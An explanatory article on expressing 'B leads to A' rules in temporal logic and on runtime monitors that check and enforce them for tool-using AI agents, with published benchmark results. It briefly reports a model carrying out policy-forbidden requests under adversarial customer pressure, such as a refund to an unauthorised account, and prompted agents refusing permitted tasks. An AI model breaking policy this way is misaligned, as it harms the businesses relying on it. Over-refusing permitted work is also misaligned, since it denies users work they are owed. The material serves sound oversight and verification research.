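# Expressing causal requirements in temporal logic for AI agent safety specifications

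## What does "B leads to A" say about an agent's behaviour?

Temporal logic is a logic for statements whose truth changes with time, such as "the printer is busy" or "the printer will answer". Philosophers developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to study tense, and computer scientists adopted it in the late 1970s to specify what a program must do while it runs. A common form in computing is linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a single run of a system. Because each formula has an exact meaning, software can check it against a record of what the system did. Engineers now check AI agents this way. These are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a task by taking actions such as calling tools.

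Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent can read the customer database, send mail and issue payments. A separate program monitors its tool calls and raises an alert when one looks wrong, such as a payment to an account that no customer has used before. The shop's requirement is that an alert makes the agent pause, so that a person can check what it is doing. If B stands for "an alert is raised" and A for "the agent is paused", the usual LTL translation is □(B → ◇A), read as "B leads to A". This is close to the English requirement, but nothing in the formula corresponds to the word "makes".

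### States, traces and truth

A state describes the system at one moment by giving a value for each recorded variable. For the refund agent, the variables might be the current tool call, whether an alert has just gone off, and whether the agent is running. A trace is the sequence of states from one run, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false of a single state, and A and B are both atomic propositions.

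The standard theory works with infinite traces, although real runs stop. In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), Susan Owicki and Leslie Lamport dealt with this by repeating the last state of a finished run forever. They call the convention purely notational, but it has a consequence for leads-to, explained below.

Truth in LTL is truth at a position in a trace:

- An atomic proposition holds at position i if it is true in the state sᵢ.
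- □F, "always F", holds at i if F holds at every position from i onwards, i included.
- ◇F, "eventually F", holds at i if F holds at some position from i onwards, i included.
- ○F, "next F", holds at i if F holds at i + 1.
- F U G, "F until G", holds at i if G holds at some position j from i onwards, and F holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

"Not", "and", "or" and "if … then" keep their ordinary logical meanings. A formula is true of the whole trace if it holds at position 0. "Eventually" can be defined using "always", since ◇F is equivalent to ¬□¬F, meaning that F happens eventually exactly when it is not always false.

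"Eventually" includes the present moment, though in ordinary English it usually doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Prior, who founded the subject, defined "it will be the case" as true only if the thing happens at some later instant. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli included the present when he applied the logic to programs, and *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) lists this among the differences from the system he borrowed. So if an alert goes off while the refund agent is already paused for some other reason, the rule is satisfied immediately. It also follows that every proposition leads to itself.

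The "next" operator causes a different problem, because whether a formula that uses it holds can depend on how finely the behaviour is recorded. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) describes a clock that shows hours and minutes with a formula in which the minute changes at every step. The formula is false of a clock that also shows seconds, because most of that clock's steps leave the minute unchanged, even though the hours and minutes behave as before. Similarly, a rule that an agent must be paused in the very next state after an alert could pass when the log has one entry per tool call and fail under finer logging, even if the agent did exactly the same thing. Leads-to avoids this problem because extra copies of a state in the middle of a trace never change whether a pause comes at or after an alert.

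"Until" (U) describes a condition that persists up to some event. Peter Ladkin, in a 1996 research report on the logic of accident explanation, uses it for an aircraft that stalls and stays stalled until it crashes. F U G is false if G never occurs. "Weak until" (W) drops the requirement that G occur, so F W G is true if F U G is true or if F holds forever.

### The formula on three traces

In the formula □(B → ◇A), ◇A holds at a position if the agent is paused there or at some later point. B → ◇A is an ordinary logical conditional, so it holds wherever there is no alert and fails only where there is an alert and no pause from then on. The □ means that this conditional must hold at every position. With the times written out, as in Lamport's *Temporal Logic* (2010), the formula means that for every time t, if B holds at t, there is a time s ≥ t at which A holds.

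Here are three runs of the refund agent. A dash marks a state with neither an alert nor a pause, and the last column repeats for ever.

| Trace | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | – | B | – | A | – |
| Unanswered | – | B | – | – | – |
| Quiet | – | – | – | – | – |

In the answered trace, the alert comes at position 1. The agent makes one more tool call, pauses at position 3, and then resumes and finishes. ◇A holds at positions 0 to 3 and fails from position 4 on, because the agent never pauses again. The formula is still true, because it requires ◇A only at positions with an alert, and the only alert is at position 1, where ◇A holds.

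In the unanswered trace, ◇A is false at every position. There is an alert at position 1, so the conditional fails there, and one failure is enough to make the formula false. Negating the formula gives ◇(B ∧ □¬A), so a trace breaks the rule exactly when there is an alert at some point and the agent is never paused from that point on.

The quiet trace also satisfies the formula, even though the agent never pauses, because the trace contains no alerts. Logicians call this vacuous truth. If someone unplugs an agent's alarm, all of the agent's traces will satisfy the formula for the same reason.

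### What the formula leaves open

The most obvious gap is that the rule sets no limit on the wait. A pause two steps after the alert satisfies it, but so does a pause two million steps after the alert, when the money is long gone. Pnueli's 1977 paper explicitly treats whether a system responds within 10 microseconds, 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds as a separate kind of question, and leaves it out. The usual fix is bounded leads-to, which requires that whenever B holds, A holds within k steps or within a stated time.

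This misleads some people who use the operator. Wu (2021), in *Temporal operator leads to always (F ~> []G)*, asked a users' forum about a small program in which a variable i takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 2 before the program stops. Wu expected the rule "i = 1 leads to always i = 2" to fail, because i moves away from 2 after first reaching it. The checking software correctly found no violation. The program ends with i at 2 and the last state repeats for ever, so i eventually stays at 2, and the rule sets no limit on how long that takes.

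Plain leads-to also doesn't specify how long the pause lasts. In the answered trace it lasts a single state, which may be no use to a reviewer. If R stands for "a reviewer releases the agent", the shop could write □(B → ◇(A ∧ (A W R))), meaning that every alert is followed by a pause that lasts until a release, or for ever if none comes. The formula doesn't pair alerts with pauses one to one, so five alerts followed by one pause satisfy it.

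"B leads to A" also allows A to occur without B. If B is an alert and A is a pause, an agent that pauses without an alert does not violate this rule. Forbidding such pauses requires a precedence rule, under which A may occur only if B has occurred before it. The LTL formula ¬A W B is a close approximation. It forbids pausing until there is an alert, but allows a pause that begins at the same moment as the alert. The two rules are independent. An agent that ignores every alert and never pauses satisfies the precedence rule but violates "B leads to A".

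The formula □(B → ◇A) describes which states occur and in what order, so it can be true even when B does not cause A. Suppose the refund agent pauses every hour to save its work. Every alert is eventually followed by a pause, so the formula is true of every run, whether or not the alarm is connected to the agent.

### From one run to all of them

A trace is one run of an agent, but a requirement normally covers all of the agent's runs. Owicki and Lamport say that an assertion holds for a program only if it holds for every execution the program can have. If a log has a pause for each alert, the rule held in that run, but this is at most evidence about the next run.

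Leads-to obeys laws that make proofs manageable for programs simple enough to reason about. One law is that leads-to is transitive. Suppose an alert leads to a message in the supervisor program's queue, and a message in the queue leads to a pause. If the alert comes at time i, the message is there at some time j ≥ i, and the pause comes at some time k ≥ j, so the alert leads to the pause. Another law allows proof by cases. If payment alerts and privacy alerts each lead to a pause, then "either alert" leads to a pause. Owicki and Lamport chain steps like these into diagrams, with the triggering condition at the top and the desired one at the bottom.

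Such proofs often need a scheduling assumption called fairness, which means that every part of the system that is ready to act eventually gets a turn. If the program that pauses the agent shares a processor with the agent and never gets to run, the alert goes unanswered even though all the code is correct.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish two basic kinds of trace property. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, unrelated to whether anyone gets hurt. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the exact definition of liveness alongside one for safety. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning with no continuation that satisfies the property. A property is a liveness property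 if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

"The agent never issues a payment while it is paused" is a safety property, because the first such payment breaks the rule and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo that. "B leads to A", where B is an alert and A is a pause, is a liveness property, because any finite record can be extended to satisfy it. However many alerts the record leaves unanswered, adding a paused state that repeats for ever puts a pause at or after every alert. Alpern and Schneider add the proviso that A must be possible. If the agent had no way to pause, "B leads to A" would reduce to "there is never an alert", which is a safety property.

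This explains why the unanswered trace, if cut off after position 3, does not yet violate the requirement. A pause could still come, so a program monitoring the run live could not yet report a violation. The full trace is a violation only because its last state repeats forever. Bounded leads-to, which adds a deadline, is a safety property, because once k steps have passed after an alert without a pause, no continuation can satisfy the requirement. The precedence rule is also a safety property.

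Some properties are neither purely safety nor purely liveness properties. For example, "F until G" requires that G eventually happens (liveness) and that F does not fail before G happens (safety). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be expressed as a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

Lamport argues that liveness is useful in practice, though he concedes that it is useless in theory because "eventually" may mean in a billion years. Something that never happens certainly does not happen soon enough, and proving that it happens at all is often easier than proving that it happens in time. He adds that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Likewise, an agent that never did any work would satisfy a rulebook made up only of prohibitions.

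### Where the operator comes from

Before 1977, a program was normally considered correct if it took an input, stopped, and delivered the right output. Pnueli pointed out that this leaves out operating systems, which should never stop and must keep responding. For them he proposed eventuality, or temporal implication, which means that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows. For example, when a request is made, the system eventually grants it. Pnueli wrote temporal implication as G(p ⊃ Fq), using the letters G and F from Prior's tense logic. Later authors write □ for G and ◇ for F, which gives □(p → ◇q). An agent that must react to alerts at any time is more like an operating system than like a program that computes a sum.

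The name "leads to" comes from Lamport. He says in his 2010 essay that he was already proving statements of the form "P leads to Q" before he encountered temporal logic, and that the proofs were reasonable in informal prose but ugly when formalised. Owicki organised a seminar on Pnueli's paper at Stanford in 1977–78. Lamport attended, expecting another useless formalism, but he and Owicki soon saw that Pnueli's operators could define leads-to in one line. Their 1982 paper centres on leads-to.

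Lamport later lost faith in temporal logic as a way of specifying whole systems. After watching two colleagues spend days trying to specify a simple queue as a list of temporal properties, he concluded that people cannot foresee what separate properties imply together. That should worry anyone who writes rulebooks for agents, since a rulebook is such a list. In response, he developed the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA). *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) explains that TLA keeps "always" as its only basic temporal operator and adds formulas about the states before and after a step, so that most of the reasoning needs no temporal logic. TLA keeps leads-to with the same definition.

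### Words for causes

The shop's original sentence, "an alert makes the agent pause", is a causal requirement because the alert must bring about the pause, not just come before it. Discussing causes requires some specific terms.

General causation relates kinds of event, as in "alerts make this agent pause", whereas actual causation relates two particular events that happened, as in "Tuesday's alert made the agent pause at noon". The shop's requirement is about general causation, but an investigator asking why one payment went through is looking for an actual cause.

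A sufficient cause is one that, in the given circumstances, is always followed by its effect. A necessary cause is one without which the effect would not have occurred in those circumstances. A cause can be sufficient without being necessary. Ladkin imagines a crash in which a large bird has wrecked an engine and the crew have also bailed out. The example assumes that each event was enough to bring the aircraft down, so neither was necessary. The refund agent is in a similar position if an alert goes off just as its hourly pause falls due.

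One event depends counterfactually on another if it would not have happened without the other. At the hourly pause, then, the agent's stopping does not depend counterfactually on the alert. Engineers can look for such dependence with an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. For example, an engineer might trigger the alarm by hand during an innocent payment, or keep it silent during a suspicious one, and see what the agent does.

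Investigators use causal language to explain why an agent kept making payments after it should have stopped. Developers also use it in safety arguments, for example when they claim that an alert makes the agent pause. A safety argument is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Can □(B → ◇A), or a stronger formula of the same kind, express these causal claims? If not, what must be added?

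## Can a monitor tell whether a leads-to rule has been kept?

To prove that every run of a system obeys a rule, engineers need a model of the system simple enough to reason about. They have no such model for agents built on language models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole system as impractical when it contains a language model, and recommends monitoring as a complement. A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or undecided. It needs only the recorded events, so it works even if nobody understands how the agent works inside. However, a monitor for "B leads to A" that reports only what is certain will always report "undecided".

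### Why certainty never comes

Leads-to is a liveness property, so any finite record of the refund agent can be continued in a way that satisfies □(B → ◇A). It can also be continued in a way that violates the formula. For example, if every later state has an alert and no pause, no pause ever follows those alerts.

This argument holds whatever the record contains. The rule could still be broken after a year of alerts answered within a second, or still be kept after a thousand alerts have so far been ignored. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) make the same argument about requests and acknowledgements in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for such a rule.

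Their conclusion applies to monitors that give a verdict only when it is certain and use only the formula and the trace. If an engineer could show from the code that the agent cannot pause once some component has crashed, the monitor could rule out continuations in which it does, and would be able to report an unanswered alert as a violation as soon as the component crashed. That kind of knowledge is available for the ordinary software around a language model, but much less so for the model's own behavior.

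### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, defined three verdicts a monitor can give on a finite trace. The verdict is true if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. They call a finite trace "ugly" if no further events could produce a verdict of true or false, and a formula is monitorable if it has no ugly traces. Every finite trace is ugly for □(B → ◇A), including the empty one, so the formula is not monitorable.

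The precedence rule ¬A W B, under which the agent may not pause until there has been an alert, is much better suited to monitoring. If the agent pauses before any alert, the verdict is false, because nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule. If an alert comes first, the verdict is true whatever happens later. Bauer and colleagues work through a rule of almost the same form, which says that a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. Their monitor for it has just three states, one per verdict.

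The general method for building a monitor translates both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata, which are finite state machines that accept or reject infinite traces. It then marks the states from which each automaton could still accept some continuation. As the trace grows, the monitor tracks which states each automaton could be in. If none of those states is marked for the formula's automaton, the verdict is false. If none is marked for the negation's automaton, the verdict is true. For leads-to, each automaton can always be in at least one marked state, so the finished monitor reduces to a single state that always outputs "inconclusive".

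This outcome is common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of real specifications, and 43 of the monitors shrank to that single state. The other 54 were small, although in the worst case a monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

A rule can also be monitorable even if a monitor can't detect every violation of it. Suppose the shop combines its leads-to rule with a ban on issuing payments during a pause. The combined rule is monitorable because a payment during a pause always remains possible and would prove a violation. But the monitor can report only violations of the ban. If an agent ignored every alert for a year but issued no payments during a pause, the verdict would still be inconclusive.

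Monitoring rules one at a time can also miss conflicts between them until it is too late. Suppose another team adds a rule that the agent must never pause. After the first alert, each rule is still undecided on its own, but together they are already broken, because one now requires a pause and the other forbids it. As Amjad and colleagues explain, a monitor cannot compute the three-valued verdict on a compound formula just by combining the verdicts on its parts. To catch such conflicts early, the shop would have to monitor the rulebook as one formula.

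### Adding a deadline

The most direct fix is to give the agent a deadline. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the temporal operators, so the shop could write □(B → ◇[0,30] A) to require a pause within thirty seconds. If the deadline is in steps, ordinary LTL is enough, because "a pause within three steps" can be written as A ∨ ○A ∨ ○○A ∨ ○○○A. Bounded leads-to is a safety property, so a monitor can catch every violation.

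The rule can also be written in terms of the past, as a ban on any state where an alert came three steps ago and the agent has not paused since. *SoK* classes "a drift alarm fires within k steps" as this kind of rule. A monitor can check such a rule at each state using what it has already read.

A monitor for "pause within three steps of an alert" needs five states: idle, 3, 2, 1 and violated. It is idle when no pause is due. The numbers give the steps left for a pause to be in time. The table shows the monitor's next state for each current state and input.

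| Monitor is in | Reads a pause | Reads an alert without a pause | Reads neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | 3 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | idle | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | idle | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

A new alert does not restart the counter. The oldest waiting alert has the earliest deadline, so a pause that meets that deadline is also in time for any later alert already waiting. Restarting the counter at each alert would be a bug, because an agent that set off an alert every two steps could postpone its pause forever.

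Here is the monitor on a trace of eleven states, with its own state after reading each one.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | – | B | – | B | A | – | B | – | – | – | A |
| Monitor | idle | 3 | 2 | 1 | idle | idle | 3 | 2 | 1 | violated | violated |

The alert at position 1 starts the counter. A second alert arrives at position 3, with one step left. The pause at position 4 comes on the last step allowed for the first alert, and it satisfies the rule for both. After the alert at position 6, positions 7, 8 and 9 pass without a pause, so the monitor reports a violation at position 9. The pause at position 10 would have satisfied plain leads-to, but it comes too late for this rule.

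The monitor has no "satisfied" state because the agent could always ignore the next alert, however well it has behaved so far. At most, the monitor can report that the agent has not broken the rule yet.

The main drawback of a deadline is that someone has to choose it. If it is too short, the monitor will report violations by an agent that was about to pause. If it is too long, the money may be gone before the monitor reports anything. A deadline in steps also depends on how finely the log divides the agent's behaviour. A deadline in seconds avoids that problem, but the monitor then needs a clock and must run a check when the time runs out, even if the agent has done nothing. Monitors for real-time logics also have a high computational overhead compared with LTL monitors, according to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* by Mascle, Neider and colleagues.

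A monitor can miss timing violations if its rule leaves out time. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a monitor found six violations in simulated medical evacuations. In one of them, the launch had every clearance and only the elapsed time was wrong. A second monitoring engine accepted that launch, which was correct under its own rule because that rule did not mention time.

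### Waiting for the run to end

If the refund agent handles one customer and then stops, the shop can wait and judge the complete trace. LTL on finite traces handles the end of the trace by splitting "next" into two operators. At the last state, where nothing comes next, the strong version is false and the weak version is true. "Eventually" uses the strong version because the required event has to happen before the trace ends. "Always" uses the weak version because nothing is left to check after the trace ends.

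Under these definitions, □(B → ◇A) is true of a finished run exactly when no alert is still waiting at the end. Owicki and Lamport get the same answer for this formula by repeating the last state forever. A formula on finite traces also translates into an ordinary finite automaton, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses this translation to supervise agents.

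But the verdict comes after the run is over, when it's too late to stop a payment. It also depends on the run having really finished. If someone restarts the server one step after an alert, the finite-trace verdict is "violated", even if the agent was about to pause. An agent that runs as a permanent service has no last state. The shop could cut its log into daily traces, but then an alert just before midnight would count as unanswered if the agent paused just after.

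### Provisional verdicts and degrees of failure

An earlier paper, *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007), proposed splitting the "inconclusive" verdict in two. Its monitor runs the three-valued and finite-trace monitors side by side and reports the three-valued verdict if it is definite. Otherwise, it reports "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on what the finite-trace verdict would be if the run stopped there. For a leads-to rule, the result is "presumably false" while an alert is waiting and "presumably true" otherwise.

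An operator could put this on a dashboard to show which alerts need attention, but it gives little indication of whether the agent will keep the rule. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) compares two systems that must grant requests, each observed for seven cycles. In the first, requests arrive at cycles 1 and 4, and the only grant comes at cycle 3. In the second, requests arrive at cycles 1, 4 and 7, with grants at cycles 3 and 6. Both get the verdict "presumably false", even though the first looks broken and the second seems to take two cycles per request, with observation ending before the last grant.

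Bartocci and colleagues therefore use the waits seen so far to predict the next one. In the first system, the unanswered request has waited longer than the earlier request did, so their method predicts a violation. In the second, the unanswered request has just arrived, so the method predicts a grant will come. These predictions match the intuition, but they assume the system will keep behaving as it has. An agent that has paused promptly for small refunds might not do so for a large one.

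Provisional verdicts can also be arbitrary. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off forever, with the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light obeys the rule, but the provisional verdict changes each time the light switches on or off, so the final report depends on when the observer stops looking.

Another approach grades how badly a rule fails. The robust version of LTL used by Mascle and colleagues replaces "always F" with four claims of decreasing strength: F holds at every position, at all positions from some point on, at infinitely many positions, or at least once. The monitor marks each claim as true, false or undecided. Mascle and colleagues tried the same 97 formulas as Bauer and colleagues, and all became monitorable.

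This does very little for leads-to, where F is "if there is an alert, a pause comes at or after it". The three strongest claims remain undecided forever, again because a suitable continuation can make any of them true or false. The weakest claim requires only one position where F holds, and any moment without an alert is enough, so the monitor usually marks it true at the first state. The formula is therefore monitorable in the technical sense, but the shop learns only that there was a moment without an alert.

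Degrees are more useful when the events are uncertain. For example, the refund agent's alert might come from a classifier that is 70% sure. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle) replaces true and false with amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which the monitor combines as evidence arrives. The user has to choose how to combine the evidence and how much belief counts as satisfaction, and different choices can give different verdicts on the same trace.

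### Which pause answers which alert?

In the eleven-state trace, one pause at position 4 dealt with two alerts. The formula allows this, and *Response Property Pattern*, a reference page on rules of this form, notes that more than one cause can share a single occurrence of the effect.

Formula progression, which Amjad and colleagues proved correct, shows how the number of alerts gets lost. After each state, the monitor rewrites the formula to state what must hold for the rest of the trace. After one alert, the remaining requirement is ◇A ("eventually a pause") together with the original rule. A second alert adds another ◇A, but two copies of ◇A mean the same as one, so the next pause discharges both.

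This is harmless if a pause stops everything the agent is doing, but not if the agent handles many refunds at once and can suspend one while continuing with the others. If alerts come in for refunds 17 and 18 and the agent then suspends only refund 17, the formula is true because a pause follows every alert, yet the payment for refund 18 still goes out.

Giving the events a parameter fixes this. If B(x) means "an alert about refund x" and A(x) means "the agent suspends refund x", the rule becomes □(B(x) → ◇A(x)) for every x. The monitor keeps a separate record for each refund with a waiting alert, and if the rule has a deadline, each record needs its own counter. In the example, suspending refund 17 closes its record and leaves the other open.

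The arguments of a tool call often already include the identifiers, such as the customer or payment the call concerns. *AgentLTL* (2026) writes rules directly over these calls and their recorded responses, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* lets a monitor store an argument's value for later comparison. But if refund 17 sets off two alerts, the refund number doesn't distinguish them. Every alert then needs its own number, and every pause has to list the alerts it answers. Some program must decide what goes on that list, and any mistake it makes will carry over into the monitor's result.

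A leads-to rule without a deadline also takes more memory, because the monitor has to keep a record of every unanswered alert for as long as it runs. A deadline lets the monitor report a violation when the time runs out and then delete the record.

Precedence rules need identifiers too. The companion page, *Precedence Property Pattern*, notes that several occurrences of an event can share one enabling event. So if the rule "no payment before an approval" is written without parameters, a single approval permits every later payment.

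### Reporting a violation and preventing one

If every tool call passes through the monitor before it takes effect, the monitor can block calls that would break a rule. Suppose the shop requires each refund to be approved before it is paid. If the agent asks to pay refund 17 and the monitor finds no approval for it, the monitor rejects the call and the payment never happens. The same method works for other safety properties, provided the monitor can block the event that would break them.

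A leads-to rule is different because it is broken when an event fails to happen, so the monitor has no call to reject. It can send a reminder or raise a louder alarm, but in general it cannot make the missing event occur. For example, if every alert must lead to a reviewer's decision, the monitor cannot make the reviewer decide.

Pausing is an unusually easy case because a monitor that controls all of the agent's tool calls can stop passing them on, which for most purposes is a pause. But the monitor is then producing the pause itself, so whether the rule is kept depends on the monitor as much as on the agent. If the monitor crashes, nothing may be left to stop the agent.

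A deadline helps a monitor enforce a rule only if the monitor controls what the deadline counts. If the limit is three steps, the monitor can block the third step unless it is a pause. The agent might then hang without pausing, but it would not have broken the rule. If the limit is thirty seconds, the monitor cannot prevent a violation this way because it cannot stop time from passing.

Proofs about enforcement reflect this limit. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that every run that reaches a safe ending complies with its specification. Runs can also end in an error, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its work.

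The shop mainly wants to stop the refund agent from sending money after an alert and before anyone has looked, so it may not need to force a pause. If P stands for "the agent issues a payment" and R for "a reviewer releases the agent", the shop can require □(B → (¬P W R)), which forbids payments from each alert until a release. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by rejecting payments, including the suspicious one if the alert goes off before that payment is sent. The agent can still read the database and send mail while it waits, but if no reviewer ever releases it, the customer never gets the refund.

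## How are temporal rules used to monitor AI agents, and what have the tests found?

To block payments between an alert and a release, a monitor has to recognise all three events in the agent's activity. Most monitors for agents check the tool calls and largely ignore the text the model writes between them. Agents affect the world mainly by calling tools, and each call has a name, named arguments and a result, which makes it easier to check against a formula than free text.

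### From tool calls to events

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. Its monitor, also called VIGIL, turns every tool call into an event that records the action, its arguments, whether it succeeded and a limited part of its output. VIGIL records reading a file as the same kind of event whether the agent uses a shell command or a dedicated tool, so one rule covers both. A checker then compares the rules with the events so far and the call the agent is about to make.

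Rules can also require two events to concern the same object. In Li and colleagues' main example, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. It estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to mark moving objects, and then checks the format of the finished markings. The rules require the agent to validate the motion estimate before using it, but the agent skips this step, even though each call looks correct on its own and the finished file passes the format check. To detect the violation, a monitor has to track which estimate each later step used.

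### Precedence rules, prohibitions and leads-to rules

Here are five rules from published agent monitors, rewritten in the same notation, where ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point". The rule about orders comes from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the rule about cars comes from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), and the other three come from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*.

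| Rule in words | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up an order only after identifying its owner | □(lookup(x) → ◇⁻ identify(x)) | precedence |
| After a money-laundering check, the agent never modifies the file | □(check → □¬modify) | prohibition |
| The agent makes at most two transfers | □(transfers ≤ 2) | prohibition |
| The agent sends a confirmation after every refund | □(refund → ◇confirm) | leads-to |
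| A car facing a yellow light at a stop line stops within 100 time steps | □(yellow ∧ line → ◇[0,100] stopped) | bounded leads-to |

Most temporal rules for AI agents seem to be precedence rules or prohibitions. Li and colleagues tabulate eight example rules, and the contracts paper tabulates four to show what its language can express. Of these twelve, six are precedence rules, six are prohibitions, and none is a leads-to rule. The examples are not a representative sample, but there are good reasons to expect this pattern.

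One reason is that a monitor can enforce these rules by refusing a call. Another is that organisational policies such as customer-service manuals mostly list conditions that staff must meet before they act, for example confirming the customer's identity. A third is that some rule languages can't express follow-up duties. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports that the FORGE system can require a past event but not a later one.

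Three of the four traffic rules that Wang and colleagues tested are bounded leads-to rules, probably because a car can break the law by doing nothing, while an office agent seldom breaks a rule that way.

These systems would handle the shop's rule that an alert leads to a pause in different ways. VIGIL has a "response" form, which it judges when the run ends, and a bounded form, which requires the pause within a fixed number of later events. The contract system, ContrAgent, would remind the agent of any unanswered alert at the end of the session and record a failure if the agent still didn't pause. The shop could instead write a stricter ContrAgent rule that the agent's very next action after an alert must be a pause, and any other call would then be rejected. Agent-C, the system in the paper on enforcing temporal constraints, would not count the run as safely ended while an alert was unanswered.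 However, its rules start from the agent's own tool calls, so the shop would have to log each alert as if it were a tool call.

### Blocking a call before it runs

Agent-C checks tool calls while the model is still generating its answer. Once the model has written a complete call, Agent-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order. It then passes the call, the trace and the rules to an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold together. If no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and returns the model to the point where it chose the tool, so that it chooses again. Returning to that point requires the model's probabilities for each next piece of text, which commercial providers don't fully expose, so with their models Agent-C requests a new answer from the start. If the model keeps failing,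 Agent-C abandons the call and sends the model the reason.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tests this on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a written policy. The researchers added 17 adversarial cases to each set, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with an unguarded agent and two other guards, AgentSpec and DynaGuard. AgentSpec uses hand-written rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. DynaGuard is a language model that judges tool calls against the plain-English policy.

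These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on the ordinary retail tasks. The times are averages over retail and airline tasks.

| Guard | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

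Agents guarded by Agent-C took 44% longer than agents with no guard but completed about twice as many tasks. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task if the agent broke the policy while doing it. On the airline tasks, agents guarded by AgentSpec completed slightly more than those guarded by Agent-C with the same model (38.7% against 35.8%).

Stronger models broke the rules less often, but users could still persuade them to do so. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, and it carried out the forbidden request in 5 of those 17. In one τ-bench task, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Sonnet tried to make the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

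ContrAgent also blocks calls before they run, but it does so by updating what remains of each formula after every event rather than by using a solver. The computation per check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run. Each contract combines an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. If the policy service fails, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

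*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports a test on SOPBench, which covers written procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others, so a guard can fail by allowing a forbidden task or blocking a permitted one. The researchers ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaged the results across domains.

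| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse too often, especially when there were many constraints. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18% with ten or more. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks that the prompted agent blocked fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent's share stayed at 98%, because its verdict doesn't depend on whether the agent understands the rules. But completing tasks still depends on the agent's competence, and ContrAgent's completion rate dropped from 90% to 68% with the weaker model.

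### Finding violations in recorded runs

VIGIL can also block calls, but Li and colleagues tested it mainly as a detector on recorded runs. They assembled 152 runs, including 72 that broke a rule in the documentation for the agent's tools and 80 that did not. For each rule, VIGIL uses an SMT solver to check whether the recorded facts contradict it.

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
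|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent gives each tool a list of permitted calls, and all its false alarms were harmless calls that weren't on the list. AgentSpec decides when the agent proposes an action, but many of these violations depend on much earlier events. Li and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this test themselves, and used the closest approximation where its language couldn't express a policy. The gap almost disappears on two other benchmarks, where a single call is usually enough to reveal a violation. On SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks, VIGIL's combined score for precision and recall is 96.3%, against 96.0% for AgentSpec.

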